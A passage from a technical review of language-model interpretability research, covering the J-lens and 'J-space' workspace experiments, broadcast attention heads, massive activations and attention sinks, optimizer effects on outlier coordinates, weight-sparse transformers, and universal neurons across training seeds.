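There are more J-lens vectors than coordinates in the residual stream, so some combination of them can reproduce almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore limit how many can be combined. They define J-space as the set of activations that one can build by adding positive amounts of at most k J-lens vectors, where k is usually 25 or less. For example, if three vectors lie in a plane at angles of 0°, 120° and 240°, one can reach any point in the plane by combining two of them, but if k is 1, J-space consists only of the three rays along the vectors. For an activation of length 1 at 30°, the nearest point in J-space is then on the 0° ray, 0.87 from the origin. This J-space component has 75% of the activation's squared length, and the remainder has 25%.

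To estimate how many vectors are active at once, the researchers added them one at a time until the next one improved the fit less than a random direction would. The median was about 25 vectors in the middle layers (about 38% to 92% of the model's depth). These vectors explained at most 10% more of the variance than the same number of random directions.

Twenty-five vectors, however, represent fewer than 25 separate ideas. When Sonnet 4.5 read a list of 80 unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read ranked in the lens's top 25 at any one comma, even counting words that appeared at any middle layer. At a single layer, only one or two did. When the words all belonged to one category, nearly the whole list appeared after the first few items, including words the model had not yet read. If the category then changed, for example from animals to colors, the old words disappeared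 within a few tokens.

Most SAE features lie outside J-space. Gurnee and colleagues passed each feature's direction through the lens and measured how sharply the scores peaked on a few words. After they excluded features that simply promote the next token, at most about 15% of the features at any layer peaked sharply enough to count as J-space features. The features with the flattest scores mostly concerned syntax and bookkeeping, such as the first digit of a page range in a citation. J-space features activated more strongly than average but, at least in the later middle layers, less often. A co-activation map, which favors common features, would therefore tend to leave them out.

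Although J-space accounts for little of the variance, it strongly affects some answers. For 90 questions like the one about the spider, the researchers estimated a direction for the unspoken intermediate concept from average activations, without using the lens. They then split this direction into a J-space component, with about 10% to 15% of its variance, and a remainder. Swapping the J-space component changed the answer to match the new concept in 61% of cases. Swapping the remainder changed it in 28% of cases, but in only 6% when they held the J-space component at its normal value. Massive activations, by contrast, are very large but nearly uninformative.

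### Connections to feed-forward layers

To test whether the weights favor J-space, Gurnee and colleagues fed vectors of length 1, one at a time, into the next feed-forward layer and measured the length of the output. They call this length the gain, scaled so that the median for random directions is 1. For J-lens vectors, the gain was about 1 in the early layers, rose to about 10 in the middle layers and fell again near the end. For the directions in which individual neurons write, it stayed near 1 throughout.

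A high gain could come from strong connections to a few neurons, so it does not measure degree. An appendix comes closer to measuring degree by comparing directions with each neuron's weights. The researchers sorted SAE features by how sharply their lens scores peaked and drew 2,000 from each of six groups, ranging from the sharpest 1% to the flattest 50%. For each neuron, they then found the feature whose direction best matched its input weights. By chance, each group would contain the best match for about 17% of neurons. In the early middle layers, the sharpest group contained the best match for up to 42% of neurons, and the flattest for 6%. The groups ranked in the same order for output weights, but the effect peaked in the late middle layers.

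The samples were equal in size, although the sharpest group makes up only 1% of the full dictionary. Weighting each group by its real size would give the sharpest 1% of features roughly 4% to 6% of the best matches. This is a range because the shares of the four middle groups are known only to lie between 6% and 42%. The estimate is rough, since a larger pool of features would change some of the matches. It suggests that features aligned with J-space are several times better connected than the average feature but have a small minority of all connections. The figures are averages over thousands of features, so they do not show whether any single feature is a hub.

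Two further comparisons are consistent with this. When neurons were compared with J-lens vectors and an equal number of neuron directions, 60% to 65% of those in the middle layers best matched a J-lens vector, against 50% by chance and about 15% in the early layers. J-lens vectors also had more strong connections, measured by summing the squares of all connections stronger than 99.9% of a random direction's.

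Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026), a summary for general readers, puts the difference in connectivity at "about a hundred" times in some parts of the network, but does not specify how this was measured. If the measure was a sum of squares, a connection ten times as strong would count a hundred times as much, so the figure may reflect stronger connections rather than a hundred times as many.

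### Does the lens pick well-connected directions?

*External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026) collects responses to the work that Anthropic invited from outside experts. In one, Butlin, Shiller and colleagues object that a method that looks for directions with large effects on the output should be expected to find ones that also have large effects inside the network. J-lens vectors could then be well connected for many unrelated reasons, without forming a common format.

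The formula shows how this could happen. A token whose row in W is w has the J-lens vector J_ℓᵀw, and multiplying by J_ℓᵀ stretches w along the directions the later layers amplify. Suppose the residual stream has 100 coordinates, and the later layers multiply the first by 10 and leave the other 99 unchanged. A token whose w is 1 in every coordinate then has the J-lens vector (10, 1, 1, …, 1), with half of its squared length in the amplified coordinate. The later layers would lengthen this vector by a factor of 7.1, compared with 1.4 for random directions (root-mean-square). J-lens vectors would have five times the gain of random directions even though nothing in this network is organized around words.

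The measured gain concerns only the next feed-forward layer, so the bias may be smaller in practice. A good control would replace w with random vectors, pass them through the same Jacobian and measure the gain of the result. The SAE features partly address this concern, because training produced them without the lens. Those most aligned with J-space had the highest gain of any group of features, and in the early middle layers their gain exceeded that of the J-lens vectors. But Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to sort the features, which may have reintroduced the bias.

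Another weakness is that the gain test feeds each direction into the layer alone, whereas in normal use it arrives with the rest of the residual stream. Because a feed-forward layer is nonlinear, its response to a direction alone can differ greatly from the change that direction causes when added to a real activation. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this and call the gain a first approximation. The comparison with neuron weights avoids the problem because it uses no input, but for the same reason it cannot show how much the connections matter when the model runs.

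The lens also misses concepts that do not correspond to a single token, so "blackmail" appears only as "black". Gurnee and colleagues built a second lens from texts that lead up to each of about 12,700 words, including words with several tokens. On two-hop questions, it found long intermediate words about as reliably as short ones, while the original lens did much worse on the long ones. Gurnee and colleagues did not report gain or neuron connections for the second lens's vectors.

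### Heads that relay J-space

Only attention heads can carry J-space contents from one token position to another. A head's weights include a matrix M that turns the vector at one position into what the head adds at another. Gurnee and colleagues scored each head on how much M lengthens J-lens vectors compared with random directions. They also checked whether M turns a J-lens vector v into something that resembles v more than it resembles other J-lens vectors. Heads that copy every direction equally well got no credit on this second test. They ranked all heads in the middle layers on both tests, gave each head the worse of its two ranks, and called the top 1% broadcast heads.

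They also chose the best heads for several other sets of directions, including neuron outputs and a randomly rotated copy of the J-lens vectors that preserves the angles between them. None scored as high on its own set as the broadcast heads did on J-lens vectors. Butlin and colleagues point out that the scores are averages, so each head might relay only part of J-space or copy it imperfectly.

Broadcast heads, unlike J-space itself, are specific components that can be deleted. The researchers set the heads' outputs to zero and compared the results with those of deleting the same number of random heads from the same layers.

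| Measure | Intact model | Broadcast heads deleted | Random heads deleted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 25 lens words that stay in the top 25 (most affected layers) | all | 67% | 86% |
| Next-token predictions that change | none | 5% | 2% |
| Injected concepts that the model reports | 54% | 9% | slightly more than 54% |

For the last measure, the researchers added the J-lens vector for a concept such as "lightning" to every token of the user's message. They then asked the model whether it detected an injected thought and what the thought was about. The model answers at a later position, so some head has to carry the concept there.

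This comes close to the fair test described at the start, because the researchers chose the heads from weights alone, deleted them as a group and matched the random heads by layer. On ordinary text, deleting these heads affects the model more than deleting random ones, but its top prediction still stays the same 95% of the time. For reporting injected concepts, the heads are nearly indispensable. However, that task consists of moving a J-lens vector from one position to another, and the researchers selected the heads for exactly this ability. The result confirms that the heads do in practice what their weights suggest, but it is weaker evidence about how many everyday tasks rely on them.

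### What the model loses without J-space

Gurnee and colleagues also removed J-space contents directly. At each token and over a range of layers, they found the ten most active J-lens vectors and removed the activation's component along each. They left out vectors for words that the intact model ranked among its ten most likely next tokens, so that the deletion would not simply prevent the model from saying its answer. They tested Sonnet 4.5 on fourteen tasks and used an intact Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, as a reference.

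| Result | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Little or no loss, even when the deletion covered the most layers | multiple-choice exam questions; finding the odd one out; finding an answer in a passage; judging sentiment; judging whether a sentence is grammatical |
| Score fell well below that of intact Haiku 4.5 | two-hop questions; analogies; trivia; Caesar ciphers; translation; summaries; sonnets |
| Loss depended on how the model answered | school mathematics, which held up much better with written steps than with a direct answer |

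The heaviest deletion reduced accuracy on two-hop questions to nearly zero. Gurnee and colleagues conclude that the model needs J-space for flexible reasoning but not for routine processing. The results for mathematics fit this conclusion, since a model that writes down its intermediate results needs to hold less internally.

The results in the table may also have a simpler explanation. In all five tasks that survived, the model can choose from a few options or copy its answer from the text, whereas in most of those that failed it has to produce its own words. Removing directions that promote words might damage that ability directly, especially in long answers, where the deletion spares only the most likely next tokens at each step. But this cannot be the full explanation, because written mathematics also requires the model to produce words, and most predictions on ordinary text survived.

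A more targeted experiment supports the researchers' interpretation. They showed the model passages in languages such as Spanish and swapped the J-lens vector for that language with the vector for another, such as French. The model then named French as the language and Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Both tasks require knowing the language, so the model must also represent the language outside J-space. This duplication limits how far J-space can dominate the computation.

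The comparison with Haiku 4.5 shows that the losses are large, but it doesn't show whether an equally large disturbance elsewhere in the residual stream would cause them too. The researchers did use size-matched disturbances when they measured how often the model's writing described experiences and feelings, and these disturbances had much less effect than removing J-space.

### Comparison with the brain, and replication

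The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache, who helped develop the brain theory, see a basic difference in architecture. Their theory predicts dedicated workspace neurons with long fibers that connect distant regions. J-space directions instead run through the same neurons and coordinates that carry everything else, so no separate part can be labeled the hub. Signals in the brain also loop back and keep the contents of the workspace active, whereas a transformer passes information through its layers only once per token. Dehaene and Naccache think the sequence of layers and the model's use of its own earlier output may partly make up for this.

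Gurnee and colleagues work at Anthropic and studied its models, whose weights are not public. They have released code for the lens, so others can apply it to open models. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on the Hugging Face site, applied the lens to Gemma 3 4B with a version of the spider prompt. "Spiders" was the top word at layers 22 to 24 of 34, several layers before the logit lens showed anything similar.

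Nanda, who leads a language model interpretability team at Google DeepMind, tested the lens more thoroughly on Qwen 3.6 27B with Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia. Swapping vectors changed the model's reports weakly but in the expected direction, and tests with several languages and misspelled words succeeded. Tests with poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda thinks may be because of experimental error or because Qwen is a weaker model. On two-hop questions, swapping the intermediate concept worked, but swapping the answer always worked better. In Qwen, a swap from France to another country may therefore succeed only because the vectors for France and Paris are related. In Claude, swapping the intermediate concept took effect earlier in the network than swapping the answer, which is evidence against that explanation.

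Nanda finds the case for some shared working memory compelling but is not convinced by all the structural details, some of which may not hold in other models. The Qwen experiments did not measure the gain, the connections to single neurons or the broadcast heads. These measurements bear most directly on whether J-space is a hub, and anyone with an open model's weights could repeat them and add the random-vector control.

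## Training experiments: models without massive activations

Some trained models collapse when researchers zero their massive activations, but the rest of each model had adapted to those values during training. To test whether language modeling requires massive activations, researchers change the architecture or the optimizer before training so that they never form. If the new model predicts text as well as the old one, language modeling doesn't require them. A worse result is harder to interpret, because the change may have harmed the model in some other way.

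### Changing the normalization

Sun, Canziani and colleagues trained about 40 versions of a LLaMA-style model with 7 billion parameters, mostly changing one setting at a time. They say they usually trained on 100 billion tokens, although their listed settings (5,000 steps of 2 million tokens) imply 10 billion. They report a single result for each version, so small differences in perplexity mean little.

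They also measured the largest activation and the "sink ratio", the share of attention heads in which some token in the first half of a 64-token text receives more than 30% of the attention on average. If attention were spread evenly, the first token would receive about 7%, so a head counts only if it gives some token much more than an even share.

| Normalization | Perplexity | Sink ratio | Largest activation |
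|---|---|---|---|
| Standard, before each block | 10.1 | 46.0% | 3,818 |
| Before and after each block ("sandwich") | 9.8 | 44.7% | 520 |
| Sandwich, but with only queries and keys normalized on the way in | 10.0 | 42.0% | 92 |
| DynamicTanh | 10.0 | 61.0% | 153 |

DynamicTanh replaces normalization with a function that limits each coordinate separately, so a spike can no longer make a token's key nearly constant. The first token still attracts attention, through another mechanism that the researchers did not identify.

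All three changes reduced the largest activation by 86% or more, and none made predictions worse. The biggest difference in perplexity, between 10.1 and 9.8, is a difference of 0.03 in the loss (the natural logarithm of perplexity). So a model of this size can predict well and have attention sinks without huge spikes.

Sandwich normalization does not reliably prevent spikes, though. The Gemma-3 models also normalize each block's output, yet they have enormous spikes. This normalization multiplies each output value by a learned gain, so a large gain can still allow a spike.

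Changing the feed-forward layers had less effect. With the older, ungated design, the largest activation was 3,369 and perplexity stayed at 10.1. Replacing the feed-forward layers with more attention layers reduced the largest activation to 637 but raised perplexity to 10.8. In that model, the spikes built up gradually over many layers. So the early feed-forward layer that produces the spike in ordinary models does so efficiently, but models can also produce spikes without it.

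### Attention sinks respond to other settings

Shrinking each head's query and key vectors from 128 to 8 numbers, with 32 heads throughout, lowered the sink ratio from 46.0% to 4.1% and the largest activation from 3,818 to 291, but raised perplexity from 10.1 to 11.3. Sun, Canziani and colleagues think small heads have too few dimensions to separate the sink's key from the keys of ordinary tokens. Small heads also have less capacity for everything else, which could explain the worse predictions. With 512 heads of size 8, which kept the total size constant, the sink ratio was still only 11.0%, and perplexity was 10.7.

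Training the model to predict only tokens with long preceding contexts reduced sinks but not spikes, whereas changing the normalization had the opposite effect. In one version, the researchers trained the model to predict only the tokens after the first 1,024 in texts of up to 4,096 tokens. The sink ratio fell to 13.0%, while the largest activation rose to 38,470, ten times its usual size. Perplexity stayed at 10.1. Shortening the maximum context without excluding early tokens hardly changed the sink ratio, which was 42.1% even with a limit of 256 tokens.

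The researchers conclude that sinks mainly help heads ignore distant text when nearby words are enough. But they measured the sink ratio on 64-token texts, and this model was not trained to predict tokens that early. Its low ratio might not hold later in a text, where it was trained to predict tokens. Measuring sinks beyond the first 1,024 tokens would settle this.

### Gates and biases that take over the function

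If the main function of attention sinks is to silence heads that have nothing useful to add, a model with a more direct way to do so should not need them. Qiu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Gated Attention for Large Language Models*, multiplied each head's output y by a learned gate:

y′ = y · σ(Wx), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

Here x is the normalized residual vector of the attending token, and W is a learned matrix. The gate lies between 0 and 1, and an input of about −3.2 reduces a head's output to 4% of its ungated value.

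The main comparison used mixture-of-experts models with 15 billion parameters, 2.5 billion of them active for each token, trained on 400 billion tokens. Each activation figure is the largest value in each layer, averaged across layers.

| Gate | Largest activation | Attention to first token | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,053 | 46.7% | 6.026 |
| On the head's output | 94 | 4.8% | 5.761 |
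| Same, but never below 0.5 | 892 | 45.1% | 5.900 |
| On the head's output, with fixed values | 471 | 36.4% | 5.917 |
| On the value vectors | 125 | 29.7% | 5.820 |

The gate in the third row can't fall below 0.5, so it can't turn off a head, and the sinks and spikes remain. It still provides almost half of the full gate's improvement in perplexity, so a large part of that improvement doesn't come from removing sinks. Qiu and colleagues attribute part of it to the extra nonlinearity. The additional parameters don't explain the improvement, because using the same number for more query heads only reduced perplexity to 5.953.

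A gate on the value vectors depends on the token that supplies the information, not the one that receives it. It can silence the first token's contribution everywhere, but it can't switch a head off at one later token and on at the next. That may be why it removes most of the spike and leaves much of the sink. (Qiu and colleagues write that this gate doesn't reduce attention to the first token, although their own figures fall from 46.7% to 29.7%.)

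The output gate also helped in a longer run, lowering perplexity from 6.180 to 6.130 in dense models with 1.7 billion parameters, trained on 3.5 trillion tokens, with the total number of parameters held equal. When Sun, Canziani and colleagues added such gates to their 7-billion-parameter model, the sink ratio fell to 4.5% and the largest activation to 202, with perplexity at 10.0. Gates with fixed values left the sink ratio at about 42%. The two teams agree that the gate has to depend on the current token.

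Another approach gives each head an explicit sink by adding a learned key and value to the attention calculation, as if every text contained one extra token. Owen and colleagues trained GPT-2 with 124 million parameters on 50 billion tokens this way. The massive activations shrank and attention concentrated on the extra token, so the new component took over their function. However, the model did worse on HellaSwag, a test of commonsense sentence completion.

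The same change did not reduce the largest activation in a LLaMA-style model with a billion parameters, trained on 100 billion tokens. The largest activation was 1,512 with the extra token and 1,416 without it. Attention went to the extra token in layers 3 to 6 and then returned to the start-of-sequence marker. Owen and colleagues had more success when they also kept the variance of the weights near a target during training. That combination reduced the largest activation to 158 and raised average accuracy from 50.3% to 52.0%. Controlling the variance alone gave 52.5%, so the extra token helped to reduce the largest activation but did not improve accuracy.

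### Why large values sit on single coordinates

None of this explains why spikes occupy single coordinates, since the model could work equally well with a rotated residual stream. A rotation that spread a spike of 2,557 evenly over 4,096 coordinates would add only about 40 to each.

Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, looked for the cause of outlier coordinates in a model with 200 million parameters, where a typical layer had 20 to 60 of them out of 1,280 coordinates. Removing the separate gain for each coordinate from the normalization step did not eliminate them. Rounding errors were not the cause either, since rotating the trained model hardly changed its loss.

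Elhage and colleagues then trained models with fixed random rotations between the residual stream and the layers. When all layers shared one rotation, the outliers disappeared from the stream but reappeared in the rotated coordinates that the layers used. When every layer had its own rotations, only small traces remained. Both models reached essentially the same loss as the original. The outliers evidently depended on many layers using the same coordinates, and the model could do without them. Elhage and colleagues suspected that the optimizer, Adam, caused the outliers, but did not prove it.

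Adam adjusts each weight separately. It changes a weight by

−η · m / (√v + ε)

where η is the learning rate, m is a running average of the weight's gradient, v is a running average of the squared gradient, and ε is a small constant. A toy example shows how this can favor single coordinates. Suppose the gradient in one direction is a steady 10⁻⁶, while in another it alternates between 10⁻⁴ and −10⁻⁴.

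1. If each direction corresponds to one weight, the first weight has m and √v both equal to 10⁻⁶. With ε at the usual 10⁻⁸, it moves by almost the full η at each step, however weak its gradient. The second weight's gradients cancel, so it makes almost no progress.
2. If the two directions lie at 45 degrees to the weights, both weights receive a mixture. The steady part gives each an m of about 0.7 × 10⁻⁶, but the alternating part raises √v to about 0.7 × 10⁻⁴. Each weight makes steady progress of only 0.01η per step, which adds up to 0.014η along the steady direction.

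Adam therefore moves about 70 times as fast along the steady direction when that direction coincides with a single weight. Ordinary gradient descent, which multiplies the gradient by η, would move equally fast whether or not the direction coincided with a single weight. In a transformer, each weight in a layer's output matrix writes to one residual coordinate, so a useful constant could grow quickly in one coordinate, while the same constant spread over many would grow slowly because of the noise. This is only a sketch of how the alignment could arise, and real training involves many interacting layers.

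Later experiments support the suspicion about Adam. Caples and Neuhaus (2024), in *Adam Optimizer Causes Privileged Basis in Transformer LM Residual Stream*, trained a 12-million-parameter model with stochastic gradient descent, and its coordinates had no special status. He, Noci and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Minimising Outlier Features in Transformer Training*, tested SOAP, which applies Adam after rotating the weights to axes it learns during training. Their kurtosis measure runs from 1, when all coordinates are equally large, to the number of coordinates, when one dominates. In a standard 125-million-parameter model, switching from Adam to SOAP reduced kurtosis from 61.4 to 5.1 and improved perplexity from 15.40 to 14.80.

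Raising ε also reduced the outliers, as expected from the toy example, where an ε of 10⁻⁵ cuts the advantage from 70 times to about 7. In a 7-billion-parameter model, the same increase brought peak kurtosis below 10 but made training much slower.

Normalization also matters. He et al. removed the usual normalization, scaled down each block's output and normalized only queries and keys. In a 7-billion-parameter model trained on 6 billion tokens, peak kurtosis was under 10, compared with over 600 in the standard model, and the loss was the same. A 1.2-billion-parameter version closely matched the standard model's loss over 90 billion tokens. They attribute extreme outliers to the combination of standard normalization and optimizers like Adam. The learned gains that *BERT Busters* identified as the cause are not needed to produce outliers, since normalization without gains produced the highest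 kurtosis in one comparison.

### Preventing outliers over a trillion tokens

Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Outlier-Safe Pre-Training for Robust 4-Bit Quantization of Large Language Models*, changed both the optimizer and the normalization. They used Muon, which treats the gradient of a weight matrix as a whole. If the gradient is UΣVᵀ, where U and V describe directions and Σ their sizes, Muon uses approximately UVᵀ, so every direction gets the same step size. They still trained the embeddings with Adam, but added learned matrices next to them. They also gave each normalization step a single gain for all coordinates.

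Their models had 1.4 billion parameters. The first comparison used 100 billion tokens and measured excess kurtosis, which is zero for a normal distribution.

| Training method | Excess kurtosis | Perplexity | Average score on ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adam | 1,818.56 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon, with Adam for embeddings | 1,575.12 | 11.4 | 41.5 |
| Muon throughout | 361.35 | 11.7 | 41.0 |
| Muon with both other changes | 0.04 | 11.2 | 41.4 |

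Adding only one of the other two changes to Muon left the kurtosis at 66.69 or 703.23, depending on the change. Changing the optimizer alone was therefore far from enough in this setup. With all three changes, no outliers appeared over a trillion tokens of training, which ran about 2% slower. After rounding to 4 bits, the trillion-token model averaged 35.7 on the tests, compared with 26.5 for a model trained with Adam.

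Attention sinks persisted here too. In the Adam model, most ordinary tokens had negative attention scores, while in the new model the scores were more balanced. Softmax depends only on differences between scores, so both patterns can concentrate attention on one token.

*Mitigating the Impact of Outlier Channels for Language Model Quantization* (2024) used a more direct method, penalizing kurtosis during training. Its 4-bit model, which had a billion parameters and was trained on 20 billion tokens, was competitive with a 16-bit baseline.

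However, the large direction can remain even when kurtosis is low. *QuaRot* (2024) rotates the activations of trained models, which removes outlier coordinates without changing the models' output. The rotation spreads the spike over many coordinates, and changes to the optimizer or the embeddings could do the same. Park and colleagues also searched for values more than six standard deviations from the mean and found none. That search would catch a spread-out spike if they calculated the standard deviation across all tokens, but not if they calculated it separately for each token. Comparing the lengths of different tokens' residual vectors is a simpler check, because rotation doesn't change length.

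### Limiting connections instead of size

All of these experiments target large values or attention sinks. They do not test whether a model can work without highly connected features, or without directions that many components read, such as those in J-space. Training models with few connections comes closer to testing this. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small transformers on Python code and set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero after every training step. Their sparsest models kept about one weight in 1,000.

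The researchers wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units, or circuit, that could do it with all other units replaced by their average values. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those of a dense model with the same overall prediction loss. Deleting a circuit's units severely damaged performance on its task.

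One circuit for closing strings used two neurons, one key channel and one value channel. These four components had a total of 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task used nine of them. The components are not hubs by number of connections, but the researchers chose this circuit partly for its simplicity. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) found that a substantial fraction of the surviving weights have an understandable role of their own, unlike the weights of dense models.

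But a limit on the total number of connections does not rule out hubs. Consider a matrix that links 2,048 residual coordinates to 8,192 neurons, with only one weight in 1,000 nonzero. It has about 16,800 connections, or roughly eight per coordinate. One coordinate could still connect to every neuron, using about half of all the connections. If the connections were placed at random, the best-connected coordinate would have only about 20.

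In a sparse model, unlike a dense one, it is easy to count each coordinate's connections (its degree). Gao and colleagues have released their weights, so anyone can compare these counts with those expected if the connections were placed at random. If a few coordinates had hundreds of connections, that would suggest that training favors hubs even when connections are scarce.

The sparse models also have drawbacks that models without spikes mostly avoid. With the total number of parameters held constant, models with fewer nonzero weights made worse predictions, and the researchers had trouble scaling beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping the circuits understandable. The method removes ordinary connections along with any hubs, so these results don't show that hubs are useful. A direct experiment would train two models with the same number of connections, but limit the number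 of connections per unit in one of them. For J-space, a comparable experiment would penalize unusually strong connections to the J-lens vectors during training, then test whether the model could still answer two-hop questions.

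## Comparisons across training runs

Changing the training recipe can remove massive activations. Repeating the same recipe from a different random start tests whether a network's hubs are a regular product of training or an accident of one run. "The hubs recur" can mean five different things, and the evidence differs for each:

- another run shows the same phenomenon, such as massive activations;
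- the phenomenon occurs in the same numbered coordinate;
- another run has a unit that does the same job;
- the unit is still a hub after fine-tuning;
- a second SAE, trained on the same network, finds the same feature.

### Why a coordinate's number means nothing

Swapping coordinates 207 and 263 of the residual stream, along with every weight that reads from or writes to them, leaves the network's output unchanged. The random starting weights for every coordinate come from the same distribution, so no coordinate is more likely than another to become an outlier. Adam favors single coordinates, but not any particular one. The same is true of the neurons and heads in a layer and the features in an SAE. Only a layer's number keeps its meaning across training runs, because layers are applied in a fixed order.

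Researchers comparing independently trained networks have to match units by what they do, for example by whether two neurons respond to the same text.

Outliers can still appear in the same coordinate when two runs start from the same random values. Puccetti and colleagues trained their three smaller BERT models from the same starting values, each on a different version of the text. Two of them developed an outlier in coordinate 378 of 512, a match that would happen by chance about once in 256 tries. The third, whose text had rare tokens in place of many common ones, developed outliers in coordinates 353 and 362. The starting values seem to help determine which coordinate becomes an outlier, but different data can change the result.

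### Outliers recur in different places

Outliers have appeared in every repeated run that researchers have examined, but usually in different positions. The standard BERT-base model has outliers in coordinates 308 and 381. Puccetti and colleagues found them in coordinates 218 and 674 of a BERT-base model trained from a different seed. *BERT Busters* notes that two public releases of BERT-base have outliers in different coordinates and with opposite signs. It also reports that a BERT-medium model trained for the paper had one outlier, while the published version had two.

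McClendon, Gallego-Feliciano and Saravanos (2026), in *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation*, compared three runs of Pythia-410M, a model with 1,024 coordinates. They listed the three largest coordinates at the attention-sink token in each run, and the three lists had no coordinate in common. This is expected if the coordinate indices are arbitrary, since two random sets of three would overlap less than 1% of the time. The number of coordinates that carry the sink, the layer where they first appear and the position of the sink token also varied between seeds.

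These runs differ in both their starting weights and the order of their training data, because the seed of a Pythia model sets both (*Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings*, 2025). *PolyPythias* (2025), which covers fifty Pythia training runs, identifies seeds 3 and 4 of the 410M model as outliers in accuracy. Both had loss spikes during training, and McClendon and colleagues used neither.

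The size of a massive activation depends on training settings such as weight decay, which shrinks every weight slightly at each step. In a 51-million-parameter model that McClendon and colleagues trained, the largest activation peaked at a size roughly proportional to 1/√λ, where λ is the strength of the weight decay. Quadrupling λ would therefore roughly halve the peak. Two models can differ in the size of their massive activations without differing in what they compute.

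McClendon and colleagues conclude that different coordinates can carry the massive activation. They add that suppressing one coordinate will make the sink re-form on others, "as the seed experiments confirm". But the seed experiments show only that separate runs settle on different coordinates, not that a model can move its sink during training. When they deleted the largest activation in their own model and resumed training, the model rebuilt it in the same coordinate.

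### When the coordinates settle

*Hidden Dynamics of Massive Activations in Transformer Training* (Gallego-Feliciano, McClendon and colleagues, 2025) followed nine Pythia models, with 14 million to 12 billion parameters, through 143,000 training steps. It measured the ratio of the largest activation to the median activation in each layer. The models had no massive activations at the start. In the first few and last few layers, the ratio usually peaked within 60,000 steps and then declined, while in the middle layers it kept rising until the end of training.

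The ratio can rise without the largest activation growing. In one layer of the 51-million-parameter model, the ratio climbed to about 400 even though the largest activation had peaked halfway through training, because the median was falling faster.

In Pythia-410M, the three coordinates that end up largest hold the top three ranks from about step 4,000 onward, less than 3% of the way through training. They take much longer to dominate, accounting for 55% of the squared length of the sink token's vector at step 16,000 and 99% by the end. The fourth-ranked coordinate eventually collapses, and McClendon and colleagues could not find out what distinguishes the coordinates that stay large from the rest.

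At step 16,000, the three coordinates also partly substitute for one another. Deleting any one lowered the attention on the sink token by at most 0.015, while deleting all three lowered it by 0.08, about three times the sum of the separate effects. Matching the whole group across runs may therefore make more sense than matching single coordinates.

### Fine-tuning keeps the coordinate but changes the damage

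Fine-tuning starts from a trained network, so coordinates keep their numbers and outliers usually stay where they were, as Sun, Chen and colleagues found for massive activations. The two outliers in BERT-base also remain important after fine-tuning, but how important varies. This table gives scores from Puccetti and colleagues on three language tests, as the average and standard deviation over five fine-tuning runs:

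| Test | Intact | Without 308 | Without 381 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference between sentences | 84.5 ± 0.2 | 81.4 ± 1.1 | 73.2 ± 2.1 |
| Similarity of sentences | 89.0 ± 0.3 | 56.9 ± 17.4 | 78.1 ± 4.8 |
| Recognizing paraphrases | 84.3 ± 1.1 | 54.0 ± 12.3 | 64.6 ± 15.2 |

Coordinate 381 matters more than 308 for inference but less for similarity. On paraphrases, the spread is so wide that their order may well change from run to run. These runs all started from the same pretrained network, so we should expect the damage to vary at least as much between networks trained separately.

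### Neurons with the same function

The best evidence on matched units comes from Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024), in *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*. They ran 100 million tokens through five GPT-2 Medium models that differed only in random seed, and correlated the activations of every neuron in one model with those of every neuron in the other four.

With nearly 100,000 candidates per model, some neurons will correlate fairly well by chance. To allow for this, the researchers also replaced each layer's neurons with random mixtures of them and found the best correlation with those. A neuron's score, called its excess correlation, is

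average over the other models of (best correlation with a neuron − best correlation with a mixture)

If a neuron's best matches have an average correlation of 0.8 and the best mixtures reach 0.2, its score is the difference, 0.6. A neuron counts as universal if its score exceeds 0.5. In the reference model, 1,253 of the 98,304 neurons (1.3%) qualified. The share was about the same in Pythia-160M and 4.2% in GPT-2 Small. A neuron with a good match in one model usually had one in all the others, typically at a similar depth. Two models could spread the same information over different combinations of neurons, so the low percentages don't mean that the models compute different things.

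Most universal neurons have a clear function. Some respond to one word or part of a word, and 18 of the 26 letters have dedicated neurons. Others respond to a comma in the previous token, to the position in the text, to plurals or negation, or to topics such as medicine. In the later layers, nearly all universal neurons raise or lower the scores of a particular group of words. Many have near-duplicates in the same model, including 105 neurons that respond to the start of the text. Deleting one such neuron may therefore do little harm, even though its function recurs in every run.

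The researchers also found neurons that control other parts of the network. One neuron in GPT-2 Medium increases the attention that a head in the next layer pays to the first token, which shrinks the head's output. Another, in the last layer, has the 15th largest weights in the model but barely favors any word over another. It makes the prediction less confident through the final normalization step, as some dense SAE features do. A pair of neurons in GPT-2 Small affects confidence in the same way. The researchers tested only one seed of each model size.

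Universal neurons tend to have larger weights than other neurons in their layer, so they resemble hubs in weight size, but they are active less often. A co-activation map would tend to show the most frequently active neurons as hubs, and those are mostly not universal.

Nandan, Chou and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Neurons in GPT-2*, tested whether universal neurons also affect a model's predictions more than other neurons do. They studied five GPT-2 Small models at three points in training. Just under 5% of neurons were universal a quarter of the way through training, and more than 80% of these were still universal at later checkpoints. Setting the universal neurons to zero changed the models' predictions much more than setting other neurons to zero, especially in the first layer.

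The comparison is hard to interpret. The paper describes the control as deleting all non-universal neurons, which would be about 94% of the total, with almost no effect. Deleting that many neurons would normally ruin a model, so the control was probably a smaller sample. The paper also doesn't mention matching the two groups by weight size, and zeroing neurons with larger weights will usually disturb the residual stream more.

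### A second SAE on the same network

SAE features also vary with the SAE's own random initialization. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained pairs of SAEs that differed only in the seed for this initialization. They paired the features of one SAE with those of the other to maximize the average similarity between partners, once using the encoder directions and once using the decoder directions. They counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner both times, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each.

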